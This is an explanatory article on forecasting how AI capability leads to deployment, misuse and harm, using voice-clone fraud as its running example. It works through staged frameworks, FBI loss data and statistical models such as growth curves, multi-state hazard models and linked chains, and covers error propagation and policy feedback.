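# Forecasting how AI capability leads to deployment, misuse and harm

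## The four stages and the two ways to forecast them

Forecasters of AI misuse estimate how soon and how often people will use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to harm others, and how much harm they will cause. For such harm to occur, an AI system must be able to do something harmful, people must get access to it, some of them must use it against others, and some of those attempts must succeed. Researchers measure these steps with different instruments, and the measurements rarely cover the same people, country or period. A forecaster therefore has to choose between projecting each step on its own and computing each step from the one before it.

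*Capability* is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Deployment* is the release of a system and its spread among users, including through downloadable model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). *Misuse* is deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, whether or not the attempt succeeds. *Harm* is actual damage, counted in victims, money or incidents.

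### Fraud with cloned voices, stage by stage

A voice-cloning system takes a short recording of someone and speaks any text in that person's voice. A fraudster can use it to phone a mother and pose as her son in trouble, or to phone a finance clerk and pose as the head of the company.

At the capability stage, the evidence consists of test scores. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person and 26% for real recordings of two different people. Other experimenters ask whether people notice that a voice is synthetic. *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a 2026 experiment with 22 participants and 16 clips in the style of scam calls, found that participants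 could not tell AI voices from human ones. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a larger experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged clone and original to be the same person about 80% of the time but recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. These scores depend a good deal on the question and the listeners, and none of them comes from frightened parents on the phone. A parent would know their child's voice, but listeners did not correctly name the speaker in about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials.

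User counts measure deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but that figure covers general-purpose AI and doesn't count voice-cloning users separately. Even a good count of voice-cloning users would not reveal their intentions, because the same technology powers accessibility tools and virtual assistants (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*).

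The natural record of misuse is the list of accounts that a provider has closed, but public evidence of this kind can be very thin. In Newsmax's *AI Helped Fuel $21 Billion in Cybercrime Losses in 2025* (2026), a retired FBI agent says that OpenAI shut down scammers' accounts in China, but he gives no number and does not mention cloned voices. Closed accounts also show only the misuse that the provider caught.

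Harm can be measured through recorded losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses. Cloned voices account for a small part of the AI-related losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, "distress scams" using a relative's cloned voice cost victims a little over $5 million, and business email fraud using AI-written messages or cloned voices cost over $30 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

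*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, helps to explain how near-perfect voice clones can coexist with only $5 million in recorded distress scams. It uses "gate" for the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and "ladder" for the set of resources the actor uses to reach it. AI supplies only some of these resources. In the phone fraud, the cloning tool supplies the voice, but the caller still needs a recording of the son, his mother's number, a believable story and a way to collect the money without getting caught. An organised fraud ring already has most of that, so the tool brings it much closer to the gate than it brings a teenager.

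### RAND's three stages

Confusion between stages is an old problem in forecasts of AI as a whole. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, deal with it by separating three events. "Capability existence" is the first time that a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" comes when people build the capability into widely used products or workflows. The "onset of societal transformation" is the point at which AI begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers checked it; it is a synthesis of existing work, with no new data.)

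Separating the stages resolves some disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different events. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap. In 2023 the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and labour to be fully automated by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the time deployment takes, but they also list it as an effect of question framing, so the 69 years are not a reliable estimate of the deployment delay.

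In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming similar delays for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable systems might even help with their own deployment. The last reason is speculative. The ChatGPT figure is solid, but it measures how quickly people adopted a product, whereas the electricity figure measures how long factories took to benefit from one they had already adopted. Even if AI capabilities now lead to deployment very quickly, a forecaster may still not know how long large effects will take to follow.

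Misuse may come before any large effects. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor before their output rose, but a fraudster can use a voice-cloning tool on the day it is released. Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to be tied to capability, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widespread.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

RAND's scheme has no stage for misuse, which is the focus of Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* (2024). They ask how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose, and they sort the evidence under the three headings that give the framework its name.

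*Plausibility* is whether X can do Y at all, even "just once". The usual way to test this is red-teaming, in which testers play the part of a hostile user. Its great advantage is that it can be done before release. But a failed attempt is only weak evidence that X can't do Y, because a better prompt, an added tool or further training might have drawn the capability out. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that Y counts as plausible once a system comes close to doing it.

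*Performance* is how well X does Y, in quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and above all whether it does better than what the offender already has. *Uplift* is the increase in success, speed or scale that an actor gains from AI. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew much attention from policymakers, but nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise established plausibility but did not measure uplift. For voice fraud, the equivalent would be to compare AI with a human impersonator on a bad phone line.

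*Observed use* asks whether people use X for Y in practice, and breaks down into application, actor and frequency. Expectations fail most often at this stage. In the 1980s US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged came from criminals who used encryption to hide. Providers can monitor prompts and responses for misuse if the model runs on their own servers. Once the weights are downloadable, investigators have to rely on leaked chat logs, criminal forums and journalism. Goldstein and Sastry expect many cases to go undetected either way, and if those cases differ systematically from the detected ones, any analysis of the record will be biased. They also warn that current use may not predict future use, because actors who ignored one generation of tools may take up the next.

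CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein works, states in its summary that the framework does not cover severity. A forecast that extends to harm therefore needs parts of both schemes and additional elements.

| Stage | Sarma and colleagues | Goldstein and Sastry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability existence | Plausibility and performance |
| Deployment | Operational deployment | No stage of its own |
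| Misuse | No stage of its own | Observed use |
| Harm | Only as part of societal transformation, which is much broader | Left to other research |

### Separate curves and linked models

A forecaster who uses *separate curves* extrapolates each stage from its own past, predicting test scores from earlier test scores and losses from earlier losses. This assumes that the forces behind each trend will keep acting in the same way. A forecaster who uses a *linked model* computes each stage from the one before. For voice fraud, the forecaster could start from the quality of voice clones, then estimate how many people will have the tool, what share of them will attempt fraud, how many attempts will succeed and how much each success will cost the victim. Each of these relations is a *link*. This method assumes that the chain includes the links that matter and that their estimated strengths will hold.

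Which approach is possible often depends on the available data. The FBI's yearly loss totals go back to 2001, so forecasters can fit a curve to them. Its AI category first appeared in the report on 2025, and a single data point can't establish a trend. A linked model of voice fraud doesn't need that history, but it does need the share of users who turn to fraud, which the public sources on cloned voices don't provide.

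Both approaches use five further terms. A *lag* is the time between an event at one stage and the matching event at the next, such as the months between the release of a voice-cloning tool and the first fraud committed with it. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur. If losses and the number of cloned-voice calls both double, the average loss per call is unchanged, and the increase in losses comes from greater exposure.

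The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 2% a month gives the event a chance of about 22% within a year. The hazard can also change over time, and it probably will with a tool that improves every few months.

The *reporting rate* is the share of real events that enter a record. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that true losses in 2025 were more than seven times those reported to the FBI. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation applied the same multiplier to everything. That multiplier is doubtful for AI-enabled fraud because the FBI's AI count covers complaints that mention AI, and victims who never suspected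 AI have no reason to mention it. Reporting rates also change. An FBI agent in Baltimore, discussing losses that had doubled in three years, told the television station WMAR that "some of that may be new reporting".

A *backtest* fits a forecasting method to earlier data and scores it on later data not used in the fit. The FBI's totals allow a crude one. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. At the end of 2022, a forecast assuming the same percentage growth each year would have put 2025 losses at about $40 billion, while one assuming the same dollar increase each year would have put them at about $19.5 billion. The actual total was $20.9 billion. One outcome is far too little to show that assuming constant dollar growth is the better method, and a fair backtest also requires choosing the curve before looking at the outcome.

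### When misuse first occurs, and how much of it there is

People discussing AI misuse often confuse the question of when a given type of misuse will first occur with the question of how many cases, or how much damage, there will be each year.

The timing of a first occurrence and the yearly volume depend on different people. A first occurrence needs only one actor who is skilled, determined or lucky enough, so evidence of plausibility bears on it directly, and a hazard rate is the natural way to express it. Yearly volume depends on what ordinary offenders find worthwhile, and therefore on the tool's price, ease of use and advantage over older methods. Volume can stay small for years after an early first case, or it can rise sharply at once if the tool is cheap and offenders already have everything else they need.

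Misuse of cloned voices has already begun, so the open question is its volume. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recounts two cases that had occurred by early 2024. Voters in New Hampshire received robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice, and an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference with a fake chief financial officer. The FBI's new category therefore marks when the bureau began counting such crimes, well after the first ones occurred. Bengio and colleagues consider the occurrence of AI-assisted scams and fraud well documented, but they find systematic data on prevalence and severity limited. Measuring volume in money can also be unreliable, because a single case can dominate the total. The Hong Kong transfer, at roughly US$26 million, was about five times what the FBI recorded for distress scams in all of 2025.

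If nobody has yet carried out a type of misuse, such as releasing a lethal pathogen made with AI's help, forecasters have no past cases to extrapolate from. They can instead estimate a hazard rate from the steps that lead up to the event, or ask experts for one. Many years without a case are some evidence that the hazard was low in those years, but weak evidence about the next year if capability has jumped since.

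### Who needs the answers, and over what period

An AI developer needs a forecast before release, mainly of whether the model could enable something that its predecessors could not. The forecast should cover the life of the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor users and tighten access later, but one that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so its forecast has to cover everything people may build on them.

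Banks, police forces and consumer organisations need forecasts of fraud volumes for the next year or two, broken down by type of fraud and by victim. For example, AARP, the American association for older people, attributes $352 million of the $893 million in AI-linked losses to older adults, and a bank can use that breakdown to decide where to put its warnings. For these organisations, extending a curve that fits past data well may be enough, provided the trend continues.

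Legislators look further ahead and face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. Sarma and colleagues think the right time to act depends on the field. Labour and education policy can follow measured economic effects, while security policy has to respond to capability, and yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. They also observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that chance. Extrapolating a loss curve has the same limitation. To estimate the effect of requiring providers to verify consent before cloning a voice, for example, a forecaster needs at least one explicit link between access to the tool and the fraud committed with it.

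## The mathematics of linked models and separate curves

A linked model needs more data than a separate curve and can go wrong in more places, and the extra work often makes no difference. Both approaches give the same forecast unless an upstream growth rate or a link changes.

### Curves for a single series

The usual starting point is the exponential curve:

y(t) = y₀ × exp(gt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is the time in years, g is the growth rate, and exp(gt) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power gt. The natural logarithm of y rises in a straight line, and y doubles every 0.69/g years.

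Real series wobble around that line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat falling technology costs as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the expected squared error of such a forecast, on the log scale, as

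K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the drift. The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks and the τ²/m from misjudging the drift. Suppose K is 0.3 and the forecaster has five yearly changes, which is more than most records of AI misuse can offer. Two years ahead, the 90% range runs from the central forecast divided by 2.3 to the central forecast multiplied by 2.3 ("2.3-fold each way"). Five years ahead it is 4.8-fold each way, and that is if the underlying trend never changes.

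Exponential growth has to stop somewhere, so forecasters often use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, after which growth slows. The rate of growth of y is k × (1 − y/L) × y. When y is at 5% of the ceiling, the term in brackets is 0.95, so growth is almost exactly exponential. Early data therefore determine k closely but contain very little information about L.

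*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited noise-free data can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. With noisy data, the fitted curve also tends to bend too soon. When the researchers fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak, the estimated midpoint kept moving to stay close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Sandberg and colleagues see the same pattern in forecasts of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. Someone who fits a logistic curve to rising fraud losses will probably predict a plateau fairly soon, whether or not one is near. Knowing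 the ceiling from another source, such as the number of people who own a phone, helps a great deal.

If the data are counts of cases, Poisson regression on time is more suitable. The forecaster treats the number of cases in year t as a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean λ(t), and assumes

log λ(t) = a + bt

The mean grows exponentially, but the yearly counts scatter around it. In a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the count falls between 1 and 8 about 96% of the time, so a rise from 3 cases to 6 is weak evidence of growth. The distribution assumes that cases occur independently, but one gang can produce dozens of fraud cases, so fraud counts scatter more widely than the formula implies. A negative binomial distribution allows for this extra scatter with one more parameter.

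A forecaster can also add the logarithm of exposure to the right-hand side:

log λ(t) = log U(t) + a + bt

where U(t) is the number of users. The regression now describes cases per user. It is already halfway to a linked model, because nobody can forecast cases with it without first forecasting users.

### A model of volume

For the yearly amount of harm, the basic linked model is a product:

H(t) = U(t − d) × m × s × c

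U is exposure, d is the lag between use and harm, m is the number of misuse attempts per user, s is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and c is the average loss per success. Any of them can change over time. The success probability can be a product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack, or come from a Bayesian network in which some steps depend on others.

A single lag is crude, because some frauds take a week and others a year. The forecaster can spread the delay over several years:

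H(t) = [w₀U(t) + w₁U(t − 1) + w₂U(t − 2) + …] × m × s × c

The weights w are the shares of harm that arrive after no years, one year, two years and so on, and they add up to 1. Estimating them from incomplete records is a separate problem. While exposure grows exponentially, the lag hardly matters for the forecast, because it has the same effect as a lower misuse rate. If the number of users doubles every year, a one-year lag halves the harm in any given year, just as halving the misuse rate would. The lag becomes visible when growth stops, because harm keeps rising for a while after exposure has levelled off.

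The averages in the product hide differences between offenders. Suppose that professionals make 10 of every 100 attempts, succeed 40% of the time and take $200,000 per success, while amateurs make the other 90, succeed 5% of the time and take $10,000 per success. The professionals cause $800,000 of harm and the amateurs $45,000. If an easier tool then doubles the number of amateur attempts, total attempts rise by 90%. A forecaster who keeps the overall averages fixed will predict 90% more harm, but the true increase is about 5%. Forecasters can avoid this error by calculating the product separately for each group and adding the results, if they have data on the groups.

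### A model of first occurrences

A volume model is awkward for misuse that hasn't happened yet. Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem in predicting when a patient will fall ill and how soon an ill patient will die. They use *multi-state models*, in which a person moves between a few defined states and each possible move has its own hazard rate. *A review of multistate modelling approaches in monitoring disease progression* (Matsena Zingoni, Chirwa and colleagues, 2021) describes the main types, from a two-state model of life and death to models in which patients can recover and relapse.

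For AI misuse, the thing that moves is a type of misuse, such as phone fraud with cloned voices. It might start in a state where no AI system can do the job in tests, move to one where some system can, then to one where somebody has used it against a victim, and finally to one where such cases are routine. The hazard of moving from state j to state k can depend on capability:

hⱼₖ(t) = bⱼₖ × exp(βⱼₖ × C(t))

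C(t) is a capability score, bⱼₖ is the hazard when that score is zero, and βⱼₖ is the link, which determines how strongly the hazard responds to capability. The formula simplifies the one in *Bayesian blockwise inference for joint models of longitudinal and multistate data*, where the hazards depend on a health trajectory modeled separately for each patient.

To get the chance that the move has happened by a certain date, the forecaster adds up the hazard over time and computes 1 − exp(−total). If the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and doubles each year as capability improves, it adds up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 over three years, which gives a chance of about 50%. If capability stayed the same, the total would be 0.3 and the chance about 26%.

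The hard part is estimating the hazards. Matsena Zingoni and colleagues show that when a rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of observed moves divided by the total time at risk. Suppose researchers watch several types of misuse for a total of 20 type-years and see two first uses. The estimate is 0.1 a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.36. Each type of misuse has only one first use, so the only way to get more data is to pool types and assume that they respond to capability in a similar way. That assumption may be reasonable for voice fraud and fake invoices, but it is much less plausible for voice fraud and biological weapons.

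A forecaster can sometimes reuse an existing estimate of a link instead of making a new one. *A multistate model for early decision making in oncology* (2018) tests whether a cancer drug's effect on survival can be predicted from its effect on the earlier course of the disease. The method works if patients whose cancer has progressed die at the same rate with or without the drug. In the trial data, the ratio of the two death rates was 0.97, so the assumption looked justified, and the predicted survival curve matched the observed one. The prediction and the comparison both used the full dataset, so this is more a check of the assumption than a forecast. Similarly, a new AI tool might bring forward the first criminal use of a technique without changing how fast the technique then spreads among criminals. In that case, forecasters could estimate the rate of spread from records of older tools.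 That estimate will be wrong if the new tool also makes the technique easier to copy.

### The Markov assumption

Most multi-state models make the *Markov assumption* that the chance of the next move depends on the present state, and perhaps on the date or capability at that date, but not on how long the process has been in that state or how it got there.

This is doubtful for misuse, and the error could go either way. If a technique has worked in tests for five years and no criminal has adopted it, the model probably leaves out some obstacle, and the hazard is lower than for a technique that appeared last month. But know-how accumulates on criminal forums, which would make the hazard rise with time in the state.

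Broomfield, Weibull and Crowther (2021), in *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model*, simulated patients whose risk of death depended on when they had fallen ill, on how long they had been ill, or on both, and then fitted Markov models that ignored this. The estimated hazards were biased, and so were the estimated effects of patient characteristics on them. The estimated probabilities of being healthy, ill or dead at a given time were fairly accurate. If this result carries over to AI misuse, a Markov model might give a usable probability that a type of misuse will have occurred by 2028 and still be wrong about how much each gain in capability adds to the hazard. An AI developer needs the second estimate when deciding whether to release a stronger model.

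The Markov assumption can be tested. Titman and Putter (2022), in *General tests of the Markov property in multi-state models*, consider a simple test that adds the time of entry into each state as a predictor of the next move. If the entry time helps predict that move, the move depends on history as well as the current state. The software package *markovMSM* offers three approaches to the same check. These tests all need a fair number of moves with known dates. In *Salmonella Fecal Shedding and Immune Responses are Dose- and Serotype- Dependent*, researchers could not test the assumption because they sampled infected pigs at fixed times and did not know exactly when each one had changed state. Anyone studying misuse has the same problem or a worse one, because investigators learn of the first criminal use of a technique only when somebody finds and reports it.

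Forecasters can relax the assumption by letting the hazard depend on the time since entry into the current state, which makes the model *semi-Markov*. Matsena Zingoni and colleagues caution that such models have many more parameters and need data on how long each state lasts. Two observed first uses are too few to fit such a model.

### When both approaches give the same forecast

Suppose that the number of users grows exponentially, U(t) = U₀ × exp(gt), and that misuse is a constant power of the number of users, M = a × U^b. The exponent b allows misuse to grow more slowly than use (b below 1, perhaps because offenders tend to be early adopters) or faster (b above 1). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

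M(t) = a × U₀^b × exp(bgt)

which is again an exponential, with growth rate bg. If users increase by 60% a year and b is 0.8, misuse increases by about 46% a year. A forecaster who has never seen a user count and simply extends the misuse series will also find 46% a year. If success rates and losses per success are constant, the same holds for harm.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from manufacturing. Under *Wright's law*, also called the experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is a linked model, with production upstream and cost downstream. The alternative is a separate curve in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Lafond and colleagues show that the two are "observationally equivalent" when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. The yearly change in log cost then equals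 the link multiplied by the yearly growth in log production, and both models have the same expected forecast errors.

Their figures for solar panels fit almost perfectly. The logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the estimated link was −0.380. The product of these two numbers is −0.121, which equals the yearly change in log price estimated without production data. The match is poorer for wind turbines, whose production growth varied widely from year to year. For them, the product is −0.025 and the observed trend is −0.038.

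Lafond and colleagues then backtested both methods on 51 products and technologies, fitting each method to five yearly changes and forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even though it was given the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. The researchers consider the time trend just as good for business-as-usual forecasts, and more convenient.

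Multi-state models have the same property. If the capability score rises by a fixed amount each year, exp(β × C(t)) is exponential in time, so a model that omits capability and lets the hazard grow by a fixed percentage each year gives identical probabilities.

### An invented example in which they part

A hypothetical fraud tool has 1 million users in year 1, 2 million in year 2 and 4 million in year 3. There are 10 attempts per million users each year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. There is no lag. Harm is $50,000 in year 1, $100,000 in year 2 and $200,000 in year 3. A forecaster in year 3 wants to estimate the harm in year 5.

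| Year and method | Users | Attempts | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 10 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Year 2 | 2 million | 20 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 | 4 million | 40 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Year 5, harm curve extended | not used | not used | not used | $800,000 |
| Year 5, linked model, users capped at 8 million | 8 million | 80 | 8 | $400,000 |
| Year 5, same cap, success rate of 30% | 8 million | 80 | 24 | $1,200,000 |

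All three forecasts fit the first three years perfectly, so past fit can't be used to choose between them. The harm curve is too high by a factor of two if the market for the tool is nearly full, and too low by a third if better voices also triple the success rate.

The linked forecasts are only as good as their cap and success rate. If users reach 16 million after all and 30% of attempts succeed, harm will be $2.4 million, twice the higher of the linked forecasts. Linking still helps the forecaster, because market research and experiments can address user numbers and success rates, whereas it is hard to reason directly about whether losses will keep doubling.

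Real data would also be much noisier in the early years. When the expected number of successes is one, there is a 37% chance of seeing none, so the counts would be unlikely to double as neatly as they do in the table.

### Curves that contradict each other

A forecaster who fits separate curves to several stages can end up with an impossible combination. Suppose recorded fraud attempts start at 1,000 and grow by 50% a year, while successful frauds start at 100 and double every year. Both curves may fit the data well. After four years there are about 5,060 attempts and 1,600 successes, so the implied success rate has risen from 10% to 32%, which might be true. After eight years there are 25,629 attempts and 25,600 successes, and shortly after that the curves give more successes than attempts.

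The impossibility in year 8 is easy to spot, but the two curves imply a rising success rate for fraudsters long before then. A forecaster who never divides one curve by the other may assume this increase without noticing.

In a linked model, successes equal attempts multiplied by a probability, which can't exceed 1. One way to enforce this limit is to extrapolate the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of the raw counts. In the example, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.154 in the first year. If they keep growing by the same percentage each year, the success rate in year 8 is 60%. This removes the contradiction, but the odds may not follow that path either.

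### How errors add up along the chain

Because a volume model is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and errors in the links add up on the log scale. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of link i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in links i and j, then

variance of log H = sum of all σᵢ² + 2 × sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs

Suppose a forecast has four links, each with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The 90% range for each link is about 2.3-fold each way, which would be quite good for a misuse rate. If the errors are independent, the variances add to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the standard deviation for harm is 1.0 and its 90% range is about 5-fold each way. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add to 2.0 and the range is about 27-fold. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the range is about 10-fold.

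Errors in the links are likely to be positively correlated, because one mistaken belief can affect several links. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI progress will tend to set the number of users, the number of attempts and the success rate too low. Some errors may offset each other, for example if offenders turn out to be more numerous but less skilled than expected. Forecasters often multiply their links as if the errors were independent, and they should at least state that assumption.

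Even an experiment that removed all the uncertainty from one of the four independent links would shrink the range only from 5.2-fold to 4.2-fold.

The spread also raises the mean above the median. For a lognormal quantity (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), the mean equals the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean is 1.65 times the median when σ is 1.0, and 7.4 times when σ is 2.0. An insurer, who cares about the mean, and a newspaper reporting the "most likely" loss could therefore quote very different numbers from the same model.

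When the distributions aren't lognormal, forecasters use simulation. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a procedure for workflows that include AI. The modeller gives each stage its own distribution and joins them with a *copula*, a function that specifies how strongly the stages vary together without changing their individual distributions. A computer then draws thousands of joint outcomes. Where data on AI are missing, Perrier uses a "lookalike" distribution from an older technology and adds a small chance, such as 2%, of an extreme result.

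Perrier's test case is an invented delivery business with forecasting, warehouse and delivery stages. Its inputs are made up, so the results are not evidence about AI. They mostly show how much depends on the way the stages are joined. With a copula, using AI at every stage lowered the average cost from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. With a Markov chain, in which the business moves between normal operation and minor or major failure, using AI raised the average cost from 39.6 to 43.9. Perrier's conclusion that AI adoption typically lowers average outcomes doesn't fit the Markov result.

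### What a harm series cannot reveal

A yearly loss of $200,000 can come from 40 attempts of which 10% succeed, or from 400 attempts of which 1% succeed. Statisticians call a model *unidentifiable* when different parameter values produce the same data and so can't be distinguished even with an infinite number of observations. A volume model fitted to harm alone is unidentifiable, so the forecaster needs separate data on at least some of the stages.

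On the log scale, the growth rate of harm is the sum of the growth rates of exposure, misuse per user, the success rate and loss per success. The separate growth rates cannot be estimated from data on harm alone, because those data give only the sum.

Recorded harm adds another factor, the reporting rate r(t):

recorded harm = r(t) × H(t)

If true harm grows by 20% a year and the reporting rate grows by 25% a year, recorded harm grows by 50% a year. A reporting rate that starts at 10% and grows by 25% a year reaches 100% after about ten years. Growth in recorded harm must then fall to 20% a year, even though true harm is growing as fast as before. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints could similarly grow faster than true harm if victims become quicker to suspect a cloned voice.

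Data on both sides of a link help greatly, but two rising series will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. When Lafond and colleagues regressed the level of costs on the level of cumulative production, a standard diagnostic indicated a possibly spurious relationship in about half of their cases. They therefore related yearly changes in costs to yearly changes in production, but acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem when production grows very smoothly. Their error formula shows that the link can be estimated more precisely when the upstream growth rate fluctuates more, so steady exponential growth makes it nearly impossible to learn what causes what, even though it makes forecasting easy.

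Causation can also run backwards. Falling costs lead people to buy more, which raises production, and a regression will attribute the whole correlation to production's effect on costs. The same probably happens with fraud tools, since news of successful frauds may bring in new users.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) avoided both problems by using data from the Second World War. The US military ordered equipment in response to events at the front, not falling prices, and production rose steeply and then dropped. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the next spring, while the labour needed per car kept decreasing. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products and indices of contract prices, the researchers concluded that production experience and the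 passage of time had contributed about equally to falling costs. The version published in 2022 gives roughly similar proportions. However, the effect of experience varied widely between products.

If the same were true of misuse, a forecaster who attributed all growth in fraud to the spread of a tool would overstate the link by a factor of two. To find out, researchers would need a sudden change in access, such as a long outage, a steep price rise, or the withdrawal of a popular tool. A fall in fraud along with use would be good evidence for a link. The evidence would be weaker if a provider withdrew the tool because fraud was rising, since the rise may also have prompted banks and police to act.

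### Feedback from safeguards and the Lucas critique

The volume model runs in one direction, from exposure to harm, and leaves out the responses that harm provokes. Providers close accounts, banks question unusual transfers, and families agree on passwords. These responses create a feedback loop in which this year's harm affects next year's success rate, so the forecaster has to compute the chain year by year.

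In the invented example, suppose that losses of $200,000 in year 3 lead banks to introduce a call-back check that halves the success rate to 5% from year 4 onwards. Users keep doubling, to 8 million in year 4 and 16 million in year 5, so harm stays at $200,000 in year 4 and rises to $400,000 in year 5. The capped model with no safeguards gives $400,000 for both years, so only the year 4 figure distinguishes the two models. After year 5, harm stays level under the cap but continues to double with the call-back check.

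A curve fitted to past losses already includes the effects of past safeguards, so anyone who extends it assumes that defenders will keep responding as before. Forecasts can also provoke responses. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current AI forecasting. A bank that believes a forecast of $800,000 in losses may spend enough on prevention to make it false, and a later scorer will then mark the forecast as inaccurate even though it helped prevent the losses.

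Offenders also respond to policy, so the *Lucas critique* applies here. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in historical data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people formed their habits under the old policy and will change them under the new one. He was criticizing large economic models made up of many estimated links. The critique is a particular problem for linked models of misuse, because forecasters build them largely to predict the effects of policies.

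Suppose a provider starts checking the identity of everyone who clones a voice, and this deters half of the fraud attempts made with its tool. A linked model with a fixed misuse rate everywhere else will predict half as much fraud. If 40% of the deterred attempts move to a tool with downloadable weights, the actual reduction is 30%. The model is wrong because it assumes that the link between access and misuse, which looked constant before the checks began, stays the same afterward.

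The critique applies to some links more than others. The rate at which listeners mistake a cloned voice for a real one depends on human hearing, so an identity check probably won't change it. The share of users who attempt fraud reflects their choices, which depend on the alternatives and the risk of getting caught. A forecaster can try to break such a link into parts that don't depend on the policy, but each part needs its own data. Lafond and colleagues attach a similar condition to Wright's law, which is useful for policy if production really does cause costs to fall. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to pose conditional questions, such as how a trajectory would change under a different diplomatic or investment strategy. Answering these questions requires links that would still hold under the new strategy, and past data from a single policy can't show which ones would.

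### The assumptions side by side

| | Separate curve | Linked model |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The series keeps its past pattern of growth | Each link keeps its form and strength, or changes in a way the forecaster can state |
| Upstream trends | They continue as in the fitted period | The forecaster can predict them, including any bend |
| Ceiling | None for an exponential; for a logistic, the data extend far enough to reveal it | It follows from the number of possible users and from success rates below 100% |
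| Lags | Constant, and hidden in the level of the curve | Known well enough to place turning points |
| Reporting | The reporting rate is constant or keeps its past trend | The same, unless the model has its own reporting link |
| Consistency between stages | Nothing prevents contradictions | Built into the formulas |
| Errors | Future shocks resemble past ones | The forecaster knows how errors in the links correlate |
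| History | Past values matter only through the fitted trend | In Markov models, only the present state matters |
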